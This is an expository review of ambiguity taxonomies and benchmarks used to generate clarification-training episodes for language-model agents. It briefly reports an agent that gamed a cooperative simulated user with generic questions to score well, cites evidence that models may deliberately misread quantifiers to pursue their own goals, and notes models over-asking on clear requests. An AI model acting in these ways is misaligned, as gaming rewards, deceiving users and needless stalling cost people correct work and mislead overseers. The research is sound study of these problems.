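# Ambiguity taxonomies for generating clarification training tasks

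## What a clarification training task is

When a request leaves something open, a language model tends to guess what the user meant instead of asking. A wrong guess does little harm in a chat, where the user can object. It does more harm when the model works as an agent, sending emails, editing files or placing orders through software tools. Developers who want a model to ask first therefore train it on requests that they have made unclear on purpose.

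Each such practice task is called a clarification episode. A taxonomy of ambiguity lists the categories of gap that the episodes contain, so the choice of taxonomy largely determines which gaps the model practices noticing.

A competent agent can act on this request as written: "Email a two-page summary of third-quarter revenue to the Berlin team, leaving out customer names." If the request left out the recipient, or used a word with two meanings in place of "revenue", the agent should ask for clarification before sending anything.

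### How an episode runs

An episode needs a full request, a weakened version for the model to read, a simulated user who holds the full one, and a score. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built all four for image generation, where the full request is a very detailed description of a photograph. A language model splits the description into separate details and attaches a yes-or-no check to each, such as whether the car is red. The procedure hides between one and fifteen of these details, favouring the important ones, and another model rewrites the rest as a natural-sounding request. The model in training sees only that rewritten request. It asks a question, gets an answer, and goes on until it stops or the user will answer no more. Then it writes out what it thinks the user wants, and a judge (another language model)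 runs the checks for the hidden details. In the simplest version, which weights all details equally, the score is

$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in H} \chi_i(y)$$

where *H* is the set of *k* hidden details, *y* is the model's final description, and χᵢ(*y*) is 1 if the description passes the check for detail *i* and 0 if it fails. Suppose an episode hides the recipient and the length of the Berlin email. A model that asks only about the recipient scores one half, unless it happens to guess two pages.

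The simulated user is itself a language model, and its instructions affect what the agent learns to ask. M R and colleagues tell theirs to answer only the question asked and volunteer nothing. In *LHAW*, a method for removing information from long workplace and coding tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) have theirs answer only questions about the removed parts; to any other question, it replies that the agent should use its best judgment. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a preliminary run that shows why such limits are useful. The simulated user in that run was more cooperative and revealed the next part of the hidden goal when the agent made a generic request for more information. The agent soon asked little else, so it scored well without learning to work out what was missing, and it failed on tasks that required precise questions.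 The fix was to train with a stricter simulated user and keep the ordinary one for testing.

The model also gets no credit for asking about anything the full request omits, even if the question is sensible. The Berlin request, for example, doesn't mention tone. A human manager would probably have a view on it, but a simulated user that is given only the full request has no basis for one.

Developers can use episodes in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, such as dialogues that already contain the right question. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and makes questions that led to high scores more likely.

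M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The model made 32 attempts at each request, and attempts that beat the average of the 32 were rewarded. On requests it had not seen, with one question allowed per hidden detail and a user who always answered, it recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7% before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 13.6% after training and 14.8% before, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. In a study with 76 participants, the trained model also helped people match a target image more closely, with fewer questions.

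### Ambiguity and missing information

An underspecified request leaves unclear what the user wants, either because it is ambiguous or because it is missing information. An ambiguous request has two or more readings that lead to different results. A request with missing information has one reading but omits something needed to carry it out as intended.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), which tests whether models can pick the right question to ask in reasoning puzzles, distinguishes ambiguity from missing information by the stage at which each causes difficulty. A model first turns the words into a problem and then solves it. An ambiguous request causes difficulty at the first stage, because the words yield several problems, each of them solvable. Missing information causes difficulty at the second. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model is asked how many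 she has now. The meaning is clear, but the answer is *x* − 1, where *x* is the number of eggs she started with, and the model isn't told *x*.

(The vocabulary in this field is a nuisance. Li and colleagues reserve "underspecification" for missing information, and so do Pu and colleagues. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, a benchmark for agents, use it for both. The wider use suits training better, since an episode may contain either.)

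Whether a request is ambiguous or missing information affects how the model should ask about it. When a request is ambiguous, the model already has the candidate answers and can offer them, as in "Anna in Berlin or Anna in Madrid?" The user can reply with one word. Asking "Who is Anna?" would make the user do work that the model could have done. When the recipient is missing, the model may have no list of candidates, so it should ask an open question such as "Who should get this?" instead of guessing two names.

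Whether information is ambiguous or missing may also affect how easily a model notices the problem. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ambiguity is usually easier to notice because the competing readings are in the text, whereas nothing in the text marks missing information, so a model can assume a value without mentioning it. This is plausible, but Pu and colleagues report some evidence against it. When they replaced a detail with vague wording such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when they deleted the detail, agents could sometimes see that something was missing. They compared the two methods on only one model, so this evidence is weak. Still, a blank recipient field stops an email program from sending and a vague one does not, which probably makes some difference.

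Ambiguous requests and requests with missing information also lead to different failures. *Clarify Before Executing* (2026) sorted the failed runs of agents that operate 3D tools by cause. On ambiguous requests, the most common failure (41.7%) was that the agent kept clarifying and did not commit to a plan. On requests with missing information, it was a wrong or unresolved path to an input file (32.7%).

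Deletion is harder to handle because the shortened request may still be complete. In an example from Pu and colleagues, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which gives an agent no reason to ask a question. They regard the shortened request as a new task, and they discard variants where the agents all reach the same "wrong" result and a judge model finds that they did the shortened task properly. The Berlin request without its ban on customer names is a similar case. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues instead delete a rule from the request and still mark the agent down for breaking it. Both choices are defensible. Most firms would mind if an agent mailed out customer names, even if nobody had told it not to. But no agent could guess an arbitrary house rule, and training on many such rules would presumably teach it to ask about everything. So "as intended"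 in the definition depends on what a sensible assistant would expect the user to care about, which the wording of the request alone cannot settle.

### One request, seven gaps

Each row below makes one part of the Berlin request unclear. The lexical, referential and scope rows show ambiguity, and the remaining rows show missing information.

| Category | What the model reads | The right question | Likely mistake if it does not ask |
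|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical: a word with two senses | "Email a two-page summary of third-quarter turnover to the Berlin team…" | "Turnover as in sales, or as in staff leaving?" | Berlin gets two pages on resignations |
| Referential: a name or pronoun that fits two things | "…send it to Anna", with two Annas in the address book | "Anna in Berlin or Anna in Madrid?" | The figures go to the wrong Anna |
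| Scope: unclear reach of a word such as "every" | "Every manager should approve a summary" | "One summary that all of them approve, or one for each manager?" | The agent writes six summaries and gets one approval for each |
| Missing parameter: a value that a tool needs | The request without "to the Berlin team" | "Who should get it?" | The agent reuses last quarter's mailing list |
| Unstated goal | "Do something with the revenue figures" | "What do you need from them: a summary, a chart, something else?" | The agent builds a spreadsheet nobody wanted |
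| Unstated preference | The request without "two-page", and with no word on tone | "How long should it be, and how formal?" | Nine stiff pages |
| Unstated constraint | The request without "leaving out customer names" | "Should anything stay out, such as customer names?" | The whole team sees the names |

Two rows need a slightly different full request. In the referential row it must name Anna in Berlin, and in the scope row it must add that all the managers approve the same summary. The referential row also shows that ambiguity can come from outside the sentence, since the same wording would need no clarification if the address book had only one Anna.

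Some rows are more urgent than others. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the model's best expected result after hearing the answer, minus its best expected result now. The question about length is worth little if most users would accept anything from one to three pages. The question about customer names is worth more, because nobody can take the email back once the team has read it. Careless scoring would also miss this gap. In AM-Bench, agents with unclear or missing constraints mostly finished the job but broke the rules on the way, so a check that only confirms delivery of the email would record a success.

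The vague goal is different because it takes more than one answer to resolve. After the user says "a summary", the model still lacks a length and a recipient, so it has to keep asking.

### Where a model can fail

To turn an underspecified request into a good result, a model has to notice the gap, decide to ask, ask about the right thing (targeting), and use the answer. The example of the two Annas shows how each step can fail. The model can miss that there are two Annas and pick the first in the list. It can notice both and pick one without asking. It can ask about the wrong thing, such as how long the summary should be. Or it can ask which Anna, be told "Berlin", and still email the Anna in Madrid.

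Li and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Zhang and Choi with dividing the task into three parts: detecting the need for clarification, finding the question to ask, and responding to the new information. The decision to ask should be a separate part, because models can notice that something is unclear without asking about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, all now old, questions with several valid interpretations. When asked whether these questions were ambiguous, most of the models said yes, often 60–80% of the time, but when simply asked to answer them, the models included a clarifying question in at most about 5% of responses. The first figure somewhat overstates how well the models recognize ambiguity, since many of them also called a large share of clear questions ambiguous, but the gap between the two figures is too large for that to explain.

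*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of agents that write research reports into those that ask about an ambiguity, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of having noticed it. Stating an assumption is often fine in a draft report, which the reader can send back, but it is not much use in an email that has already been sent.

Knowing what to ask about is a separate skill from noticing that something is missing. In logic puzzles with missing facts, Huang and colleagues found that models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one (0.6% of cases). But when two facts were missing, no model named the right pair more than 40% of the time. These puzzles have one correct set of questions, which emails rarely do, so the shortfall may be a different size for emails. To test the last step, using the replies, the same researchers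 gave different models identical transcripts of finished Twenty Questions games. Some models found the answer much more reliably than others.

Scoring only the final result makes it hard to tell whether a model's questions helped. Huang and colleagues note that on MediQ, a set of medical cases, a mid-sized model chose the correct answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from the incomplete information alone. If the model had been allowed to ask questions, many of those correct answers would have looked like the result of good questioning.

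### Where the categories come from

The oldest categories come from linguistics and cover ambiguity in words, sentence structure, reference and scope. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) follows this tradition for question answering, distinguishing missing components, undetermined words or references, and undetermined perspective or granularity. Dialogue research starts from what speakers do. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that in conversations where an architect instructs a builder, people's clarification questions rarely target linguistic ambiguities directly, which is some reason for caution about purely linguistic taxonomies. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes linguistic ambiguity as one of five types, alongside intent, contextual, epistemic and interactional ambiguity.

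Question-answering researchers tend to sort ambiguities by what the answer depends on. Su and Cardie's list includes time, place and version, such as which film of *Annie* a question refers to. The goals, context and constraints in AM-Bench come partly from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that establishes what a system must do. They also come from research on agents, including LHAW, whose four dimensions Pu and colleagues drew from the ways agents failed.

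These lists are inconsistent with one another. The survey *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In et al., 2025) compares four taxonomies and shows one question with two different labels. The question, which asks for the real name of Gwen Stacy in *The Amazing Spider-Man*, is a "what" question with missing elements in the taxonomy of CLAMBER, a benchmark of ambiguous queries, but Zhang and Choi put it under literal versus implied meaning. The same label can also have different meanings. "Pragmatic" refers to dependence on context in one of the four taxonomies and to the gap between literal and intended meaning in another. "Scope" in linguistics concerns the reach of words like "every", but Su and Cardie use it for level of detail, as in asking where the fighting took place in the First World War.

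Much of the disagreement between taxonomies comes from sorting by different things. A linguistic taxonomy sorts by cause, such as a word with two senses. AM-Bench and LHAW sort by what information is missing, regardless of the wording. Zhang and Choi's "multiple valid outputs" category is based on the possible responses. Their example asks when West Germany won the World Cup, which a model could answer with a list of years instead of asking the user a question. The same gap can fit all three schemes. For example, "do something with the revenue figures" is vaguely worded, lacks a goal, and calls for an open question. *Clarify Before Executing* counts a request to "create something" as ambiguous, while AM-Bench's definitions would class it as missing a goal because it states no deliverable.

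Tanjim and colleagues propose merging all types of ambiguity into syntactic, semantic and contextual ambiguity. These categories may be enough for a survey of question answering, but they suit training less well. The contextual category includes unclear reference and scope, where the model could offer the user a choice of readings. It also includes questions that lack a date or a place, where the model has to ask for the value. Contradictory requests, which fit neither definition neatly, are classed as semantic ambiguity, along with words that have two senses. A developer who generated episodes from these three categories could fill the contextual one entirely with missing dates and never give the model a case like the two Annas.

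## Lexical, referential and scope ambiguity

A writer can test a request for lexical, referential or scope ambiguity by writing each reading as an unambiguous sentence, then looking for a situation in which following one would give a different result from following another. If no such situation could arise, the ambiguity is harmless and asking about it wastes the user's time.

Two datasets apply this test in a form that people or programs can check. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. Its dataset, AmbiEnt, pairs "John and Anna are married" with "John and Anna are not a couple." If the first sentence means that they are married to each other, it contradicts the second. If it means only that each has a spouse, the second could be true or false. The first sentence is ambiguous because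 its relation to the second depends on how it is read. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) uses databases instead. It defines a question as ambiguous if it translates into at least two queries in SQL, the standard database language, that return different results from the same database. This is closer to what an agent needs, because the same question may need clarifying with one database but not with another.

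### Definitions and tests

A request is lexically ambiguous when one of its words has two senses that both fit, like "turnover" in the Berlin request. The test is to replace the word with a synonym for each sense ("sales", "staff departures") and see whether both versions are plausible. A vague word such as "tall" isn't lexically ambiguous, since it has one sense with no exact boundary, and Liu and colleagues discarded examples that depended on such words. Saparina and Lapata, however, use "vague" for a general term that matches several database entries. "Banking institution", for instance, might cover banks, branches or both. An agent can reasonably ask which is meant, because the user has definite options to choose from.

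Referential ambiguity arises when a name, pronoun or description fits two or more things. The test is to replace the expression with each candidate and see whether the sentence still makes sense. *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) gives the example of a conversation that mentions a helicopter, an owl and a drum, after which the user asks, "Why can it fly?" "It" could mean the helicopter or the owl, but not the drum. If the conversation had mentioned only the helicopter and the drum, no clarifying question would be needed.

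Syntactic ambiguity is about how words group together, and brackets reveal it. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to [horror films and thrillers] or only to [thrillers]. In SQL the difference is a single pair of brackets:

- `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20` applies the budget to both genres.
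- `genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller' AND budget = 20` applies it only to thrillers, because SQL evaluates AND before OR.

Linguists call this attachment ambiguity, because the phrase about the budget can attach to more or less of what comes before it.

Scope ambiguity can remain even when every word and reference is clear. It concerns which of two words such as "every", "a" or "not" applies first. "Every manager approved a summary" has two logical forms. One says that for every manager there is some summary that he or she approved:

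$$\forall x\,\bigl(\text{Manager}(x) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Summary}(y) \wedge \text{Approved}(x,y))\bigr)$$

The other says that there is one summary that every manager approved:

$$\exists y\,\bigl(\text{Summary}(y) \wedge \forall x\,(\text{Manager}(x) \rightarrow \text{Approved}(x,y))\bigr)$$

Suppose three managers each approved only the summary for their own department. The first formula is then true and the second false. The reverse cannot happen, because if all three approved the same summary, each approved some summary.

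This asymmetry matters when writing episodes. If the hidden request only requires every manager to approve something, an agent that sends one summary to all of them passes under either reading without asking. The question is necessary only if the user wants the shared summary or the check requires separate ones.

Scope ambiguity also depends on the language. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) discusses a long-standing view that Chinese sentences of this kind allow only the reading that follows the word order, although some experiments suggest otherwise. Some English scope episodes may therefore no longer be ambiguous when translated into Chinese.

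Some cases fit more than one category. Liu and colleagues assigned these to the first matching category on a fixed list that began with lexical ambiguity. Any such rule is somewhat arbitrary, but without one, two people labelling the same episodes will get different counts.

### Building an episode

For a lexical episode, the developer replaces a word in the full request with one that has the same sense and at least one other, as when "turnover" replaces "revenue". When this fails, it is usually because a neighbouring word reveals the intended sense, as in "turnover by product line", which can hardly mean resignations. The two senses must also lead to different results. Saparina and Lapata criticise earlier datasets for adding copies of tables under a second name, such as a "Scriptwriters" table with the same contents as "Screenwriters", because no sensible database would contain both. By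 their own definition, such a copy would not create an ambiguity, since both tables return the same rows.

An episode can create referential ambiguity through a change to the context rather than the request, for example by adding a second Anna to the address book. Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering*. They ask how many points John has, using a table with two Johns, one with 4 points and one with 1. Adding a candidate doesn't make the request ambiguous if the user could not mean the new candidate, or if the rest of the context makes clear which one they mean. If the user has spent the morning writing to Anna in Berlin about revenue, few people would need to ask which Anna.

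An agent can also miss an ambiguity because it never sees the second candidate. Osés Grijalba and colleagues gave models 300 ambiguous questions about tables, covering six kinds of ambiguity, without hinting that anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 52 of them when the table was in its prompt, but only 15 when it had just a description of the table and had to write code to query it. An agent that searches an address book for "Anna" and takes the first result can miss a second Anna in much the same way. Its training episodes should presumably let it find the second Anna with its tools, and reward it for looking.

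Sentences with scope or attachment ambiguity are easy to write. The developer needs a phrase with two quantifiers, or a modifier that could apply to one item or two. It is harder to create a context in which both readings are sensible and give different results. The AMBROSIA question "What activities does each gym offer?" can be read as a request for a separate list for each gym or for the activities that all the gyms have in common. If the gyms have nothing in common, the second reading returns an empty list. The ambiguity in "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire" makes no difference to the result if every screenwriter in the database has such a contract, because both groupings give the same names.

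### AmbiEnt and AMBROSIA

AmbiEnt contains 1,645 pairs of sentences, of which 35.2% are ambiguous. Each ambiguous pair comes with a rewrite for every reading, such as "are both married" and "are married to each other". Liu and colleagues wrote 142 pairs themselves or took them from textbooks and older datasets. For the rest, they showed InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, groups of similar pairs that included one on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and had it write more like them. This produced 104,071 drafts, which automatic filters cut to 16,826. Linguistics students labelled 2,616 of these, with two students per pair, and 1,503 remained after the students discarded some and the rest went through a final review.

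The researchers then checked whether ordinary readers saw the same ambiguities. Nine crowdworkers each gave one verdict on every ambiguous pair, and their agreement was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a rewrite replaced the ambiguous sentence, agreement rose to 0.67, so most of the disagreement came from the sentences rather than the readers. The workers also accepted 96.7% of the rewrites as possible meanings, compared with 46.7% of the loose paraphrases included as decoys.

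A developer could use this format for clarification episodes. The rewrite would be the full request, and the model would read the ambiguous sentence. The pairs themselves are less useful, because they are mostly statements, and Liu and colleagues considered the dataset too small to set any of it aside for training.

AMBROSIA is closer to a set of agent tasks. Saparina and Lapata found that most existing test databases resolved the ambiguity in the questions they wanted to ask, so they generated new ones. They began with a template of the structure each category needs. For the gym question, several gyms offer several classes, and all of them offer yoga. OpenChat, a small open model, filled in the templates for 16 domains such as banking and health, and the researchers kept 881 of its 1,883 suggestions. OpenChat then wrote the code to create and fill the tables. The researchers removed code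 that would not run and databases that looked unnatural, which left 846 databases.

For scope and attachment, a program generated the SQL for both readings and ran it to confirm that the results differed and were not empty. It also drafted a question, often in odd English ("What Name of Classes do we have for every Gyms?"). Crowdworkers with experience of SQL or databases rewrote the drafts as natural questions and wrote out both readings. The dataset has 501 scope questions, 362 attachment questions and 414 vague ones. It leaves out lexical ambiguity, which Saparina and Lapata considered less common in databases.

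The original scores on both datasets are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, GPT-4 produced acceptable rewrites for 32% of a sample from AmbiEnt. In 2024, the best model on AMBROSIA, Llama 3 70B, found every reading of only 1.9% of ambiguous questions. When it got at least one reading of an attachment question right, it chose the wider grouping in 98.2% of cases. Attachment seemed to be the hardest category, probably in large part because the SQL was hard to write, since Llama answered only 24.0% of the clear attachment questions correctly, against 90.4% of the clear scope questions. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which used AMBROSIA questions in a user study, also describes the SQL for attachment and scope questions as longer and more complex than the SQL for vague questions.

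Newer models do better but still seldom find every reading. In their later paper, Saparina and Lapata told models to look for ambiguity and list the possible readings. GPT-5.4 found all of them for 16.0% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14.5%. Both models now have successors, so the best current systems may do better. Training on this kind of question evidently helped much more than model size. Reinforcement learning on AMBROSIA's training questions raised the score of a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters from 3.8% to 74.1%.

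Some of that practice may be specific to the dataset. Saparina and Lapata also tested the trained model on AmbiQT, where, as *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) points out, the ambiguity comes from the database's design, not the sentence's structure. The model found all the readings for 49.1% of questions. The same model after supervised fine-tuning scored 58.8% on AMBROSIA but 9.1% on AmbiQT, slightly below its score with no training. Saparina and Lapata think it had learned the typical database structures and question templates instead of how to spot ambiguity. Generating episodes from a few sentence templates carries the same risk.

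These scores measure whether a model can list readings, not whether it asks the user to choose between them. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on AMBROSIA questions with a simulated user who knew the intended reading. When they weren't told that the questions were ambiguous, both models usually answered immediately. Only 37.6% of Claude's conversations and 36.0% of GPT-5.4's were free of wrong assumptions and of repeated or irrelevant questions. This is no better than guessing, since a model that always gave one valid reading and never asked would be right first time in about 42% of conversations. That figure follows from the test's design, which takes each reading in turn as the intended one (1,141 questions, 2,689 readings).

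GPT-5.4 was easy to prompt into asking questions, but its questions were poorly targeted. Telling it to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity cut wrong assumptions from 0.89 to 0.34 per conversation, but irrelevant questions rose from almost none to 1.64 on the paper's weighted count, and the share of clean conversations fell to 17.4%. More careful instructions, refined by reviewing faulty conversations, raised that share to 44.8%. Some of the reviewed conversations came from AMBROSIA itself, which probably inflated the result a little.

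### Pronouns with two possible referents

Ellinger and Groh studied referential ambiguity in about the shortest conversations that allow it. The user asks for one sentence about each of several things, then asks a question like the one about flying. The dataset uses eight such questions. It has 227 conversations in which two things fit the pronoun and 52 in which only one does, in English, Arabic, French, Russian and Chinese. They tested DeepSeek v3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are all old models now.

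A response to an ambiguous question counted as correct if it asked for clarification, hedged ("if you mean the owl…") or answered for both candidates. On average, the models gave an outright answer 77.7% of the time, and 97.0% of the time when the user also asked for simple language. Some outright answers covered both candidates, so these figures overstate how often models committed to one reading. The weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Llama, did commit to one reading most of the time, since fewer than one in five of their responses were correct in every language. GPT-4o did much better in English (81.1%), mainly by hedging, but fell to 18.1% when asked for simple language. That drop is worrying because people who ask for simple language may well be the least able to spot a wrong guess.

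GPT-4o's score in English fell to 44.5% when it was prompted to reason first, resolving what it could with common sense and asking about anything still unclear. About half the time, it answered for one plausible candidate and ignored the other. When the order of the three candidates varied, untrained Llama picked the last one 46.7% of the time and the middle one 17.4%. Episodes should therefore present the candidates in random order, or a model may learn where the right answer usually appears.

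Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama with direct preference optimization, which makes the better of two replies to the same conversation more likely. Apart from a few general examples, all 1,388 pairs of replies involved the question about flying. On the other seven questions, correct responses rose from 13.5% to 96.5%, and asking for simple language now reduced them only slightly. The trained model asked for clarification in 60.0% of its responses and hedged in 36.1%.

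The scoring overstates this result because it counts any clarifying question as correct, so a model that always asked would score 100%. A stricter measure is the share of all responses that mention both plausible candidates and nothing else, as a well-targeted question would. That share still rose substantially, from about 4% to 41%. But the trained model also asked and hedged more often when only one candidate fitted, possibly because just nine of the 1,388 training pairs had a clear referent.

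Too many clear cases can have the opposite effect, teaching a model to give only one answer even when a question is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata trained on three ambiguous questions for every clear one. When they instead used AMBROSIA's natural proportions, with more than twice as many clear questions as ambiguous ones, their model found every reading for only 9.2% of ambiguous questions, down from 74.1%.

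Models can over-ask even without training on ambiguous examples. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, on pronouns. With one prompt, o3 recognized 84.5% of the ambiguous pronouns but resolved only 36.0% of the clear ones. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models often called clear Chinese sentences ambiguous.

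Training on pronouns did carry over to another category. The trained Llama acknowledged more than one sense in 97.9% of French cases when asked to define words with several meanings, up from 15.2%, and it improved in most other settings. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the model understands word senses any better, because a model that had only become more cautious about everything would also improve on this test.

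### Are these requests too rare to matter?

One objection to training on sentences like these is that their ambiguity rarely matters outside linguistics. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Koller and colleagues that 5% of sentences in one collection of parsed text have at least 650,000 possible analyses when every scope reading is included. Readers notice almost none of these analyses, because context and common sense rule out all but one. The dialogue research mentioned earlier also found that people's own clarification questions rarely target linguistic ambiguity. A model that practised heavily on such sentences might learn to ask about distinctions that no user has considered.

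The frequency data are patchy, and none come from requests to agents. Osés Grijalba and colleagues cite an analysis that found more than half of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, to be ambiguous. In Abg-CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, 741 of 6,468 training questions (11%) are ambiguous, mostly because of unclear references. In a sample of 100 ambiguous pairs from AmbiEnt, lexical ambiguity made up 20.0% of the labels, syntactic 8.6%, scope 7.6% and reference only 2.9%. The largest group, at 44.8%, was pragmatic ambiguity, where the literal and implied meanings differ. Liu and colleagues warn that these shares may not match natural language. Unclear reference is much rarer in AmbiEnt than among the ambiguous questions in Abg-CoQA, so a developer cannot take the right proportions from either dataset.

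Even a rare ambiguity can be worth training for if wrong guesses do enough harm. Suppose that one email request in ten leaves the length of a summary open, one in a thousand could go to either of two Annas, and the agent guesses wrong half the time in both cases. If a summary of the wrong length wastes a minute of the user's time, the two ambiguities do equal harm overall when sending a summary to the wrong Anna wastes 100 minutes. Sending customer names to the wrong person could easily do more harm than that.

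Scope ambiguity can also cause harm when an agent controls something physical. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) describes an instruction for rovers to stay out of a hazardous area. It could mean that each rover can avoid some area, possibly a different one for each, or that there is a single area they can all avoid. If the operator meant the second and the system followed the first, a rover could drive into the area the operator had in mind. Saparina and Lapata also cite evidence that models can deliberately misread quantifiers or bracketing to pursue their own goals over the user's. If so, practice with these sentences has some value beyond preventing honest mistakes.

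The consequences of a wrong guess are a stronger reason to train on referential ambiguity than on the other types. Two people called Anna or two files called "report" are ordinary, and a developer can add either to an episode without writing a strange sentence. The reason is weaker for scope and attachment ambiguity when the agent is only looking something up, because it can show both answers and let the user pick. It can't do that when sending an email or moving a rover, so episodes about scope and attachment are best built around actions that are hard to undo.

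## Missing parameters in tool calls

Missing parameters are easier to generate than any of the ambiguities above, because a tool's description already lists what a request must contain. This description, called a schema, gives the tool's name, its parameters (also called arguments), the values each parameter can take and which parameters are required. A parameter is missing if it is required and the request doesn't supply its value. To create a task, the developer can delete one required value from a complete request, without having to think of a second reading or a context in which two readings give different results. The right question asks for the deleted value.

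### A booking example

Suppose a user writes, "Book a room in the Berlin office on Thursday to go over the revenue summary." The booking tool takes six arguments.

| Argument | Status in the schema | In the request? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `office` | Required | Yes, Berlin | Use it |
| `date` | Required | Yes, Thursday | Use it |
| `start_time` | Required | No | Ask "What time should it start?" |
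| `employee_id` | Required | No | Look it up in the user's profile |
| `duration` | Default of 60 minutes | No | Use the default and mention it when confirming |
| `catering` | Optional | No | Leave it empty |

Subtracting *P* from *R* leaves the start time and the employee ID. Asking for the ID would waste the user's time, since the agent can find it. If *L* is the set of arguments that the agent can look up, the arguments to ask about are

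$$R \setminus (P \cup L)$$

which here contains only the start time. The duration and the catering never enter the calculation, because neither is required.

The schema doesn't list *L*, so the developer has to work it out from the other tools and data in the episode. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to call "Alex from work". The address book has two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent doesn't need to ask which one the user means. The paper's other example shows that defaults can be risky. The user wants to text Maya about party supplies, and an agent that uses her default number sends the message to her work phone.

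"Required" means only that the tool fails without the argument, so an assistant may still need to ask about an optional one. For example, a flight-booking tool may treat the return date as optional because some people fly one way, but someone who asks for flights to a two-day conference would expect the assistant to ask when they want to return.

Once these exceptions are handled, labeling takes little work. The generator records which value it removed, so a program can check whether the agent asked about that argument and whether its final call matches the original. The complete requests are also useful as cases where the agent should act without asking.

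### Sorting flawed tool requests

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write a request for each of 100 tools, then sorted the flawed requests by type. Of these, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained errors such as a wrong password, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% could refer to more than one thing, such as a film title with several versions. These shares are some reason to start with missing parameters. The volunteers could see the tools' descriptions, though, and people who have never seen them probably leave out more. For their benchmark, NoisyToolBench, the researchers edited 200 clear requests by hand to add the four flaws, and wrote the expected question and its answer for each.

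Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) use different categories for ReIn, a method that helps customer-service agents recover when a conversation goes wrong. They inserted ambiguous and unsupported requests into 98 airline and retail tasks, producing 588 test conversations. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use, has one category in which a needed value is missing and one in which the needed function is missing.

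| Problem | NoisyToolBench | ReIn | Berkeley leaderboard | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needed value is absent | Missing key information | None | Missing parameter | Ask for it |
| The words fit several things | Multiple references | Anaphora, multiple interpretation | None | Offer the candidates |
| Details are wrong or conflict | Errors | Contradiction | None | Ask for a correction |
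| No tool does the job | Beyond tool capabilities | Unsupported action or domain | Missing function | Say so |
| The tool lacks the chosen option | Beyond tool capabilities | Unsupported parameter | None | Say so and offer what exists |

Merging these lists by name would wrongly combine two "parameter" problems. In the Berkeley test, the user has left out a value, whereas in ReIn the user has given one that the service cannot accept.

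A developer can tell a missing value from a request that no tool can serve by imagining that the user answers every question the agent might ask. If some tool could then do the job, a value was missing. If the user wants a taxi and the agent can only book rooms, no answer will help, and asking "What time do you need it?" wrongly implies that a taxi is coming. Models of the time were poor at recognizing such requests unless told to check. GPT-4o told the user that a request was beyond its tools in only 10% of the relevant NoisyToolBench cases, but in 92% when its prompt told it to check.

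### Generating the errors in DiGiT-TC

DiGiT-TC, a pipeline from IBM Research, generates both missing values and missing functions as part of longer conversations. It needs only schemas, because a language model makes up the tools' outputs. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, describe these steps:

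1. The program samples some tools and a user persona, and a language model adds details such as the user's profession and location.
2. The model writes a sequence of tool calls in which later calls use the outputs of earlier ones. The program keeps the largest connected group and drops the rest.
3. The program picks some of the earlier calls to leave implicit. The model then writes a user request that mentions only the others.
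4. The model works backwards from that request to a new set of tool calls. If any of the original argument values are absent from them, the program discards the example.
5. The model simulates the tools' outputs and summarizes the result for the user.
6. The model adds errors. For a missing parameter, it receives the complete request, the tool calls and a list of values to remove. It writes a nearly identical request without those values, a short question asking for them, and the user's answer. For a missing function, it writes a brief statement that the available tools are insufficient.

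In the paper's example of a missing parameter, the user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan, the user replies with $8,000 and 60 months, and the assistant calls the calculator with all four values. Crouse and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, to write the conversations, and estimate that 5,000 of them cost about $75.

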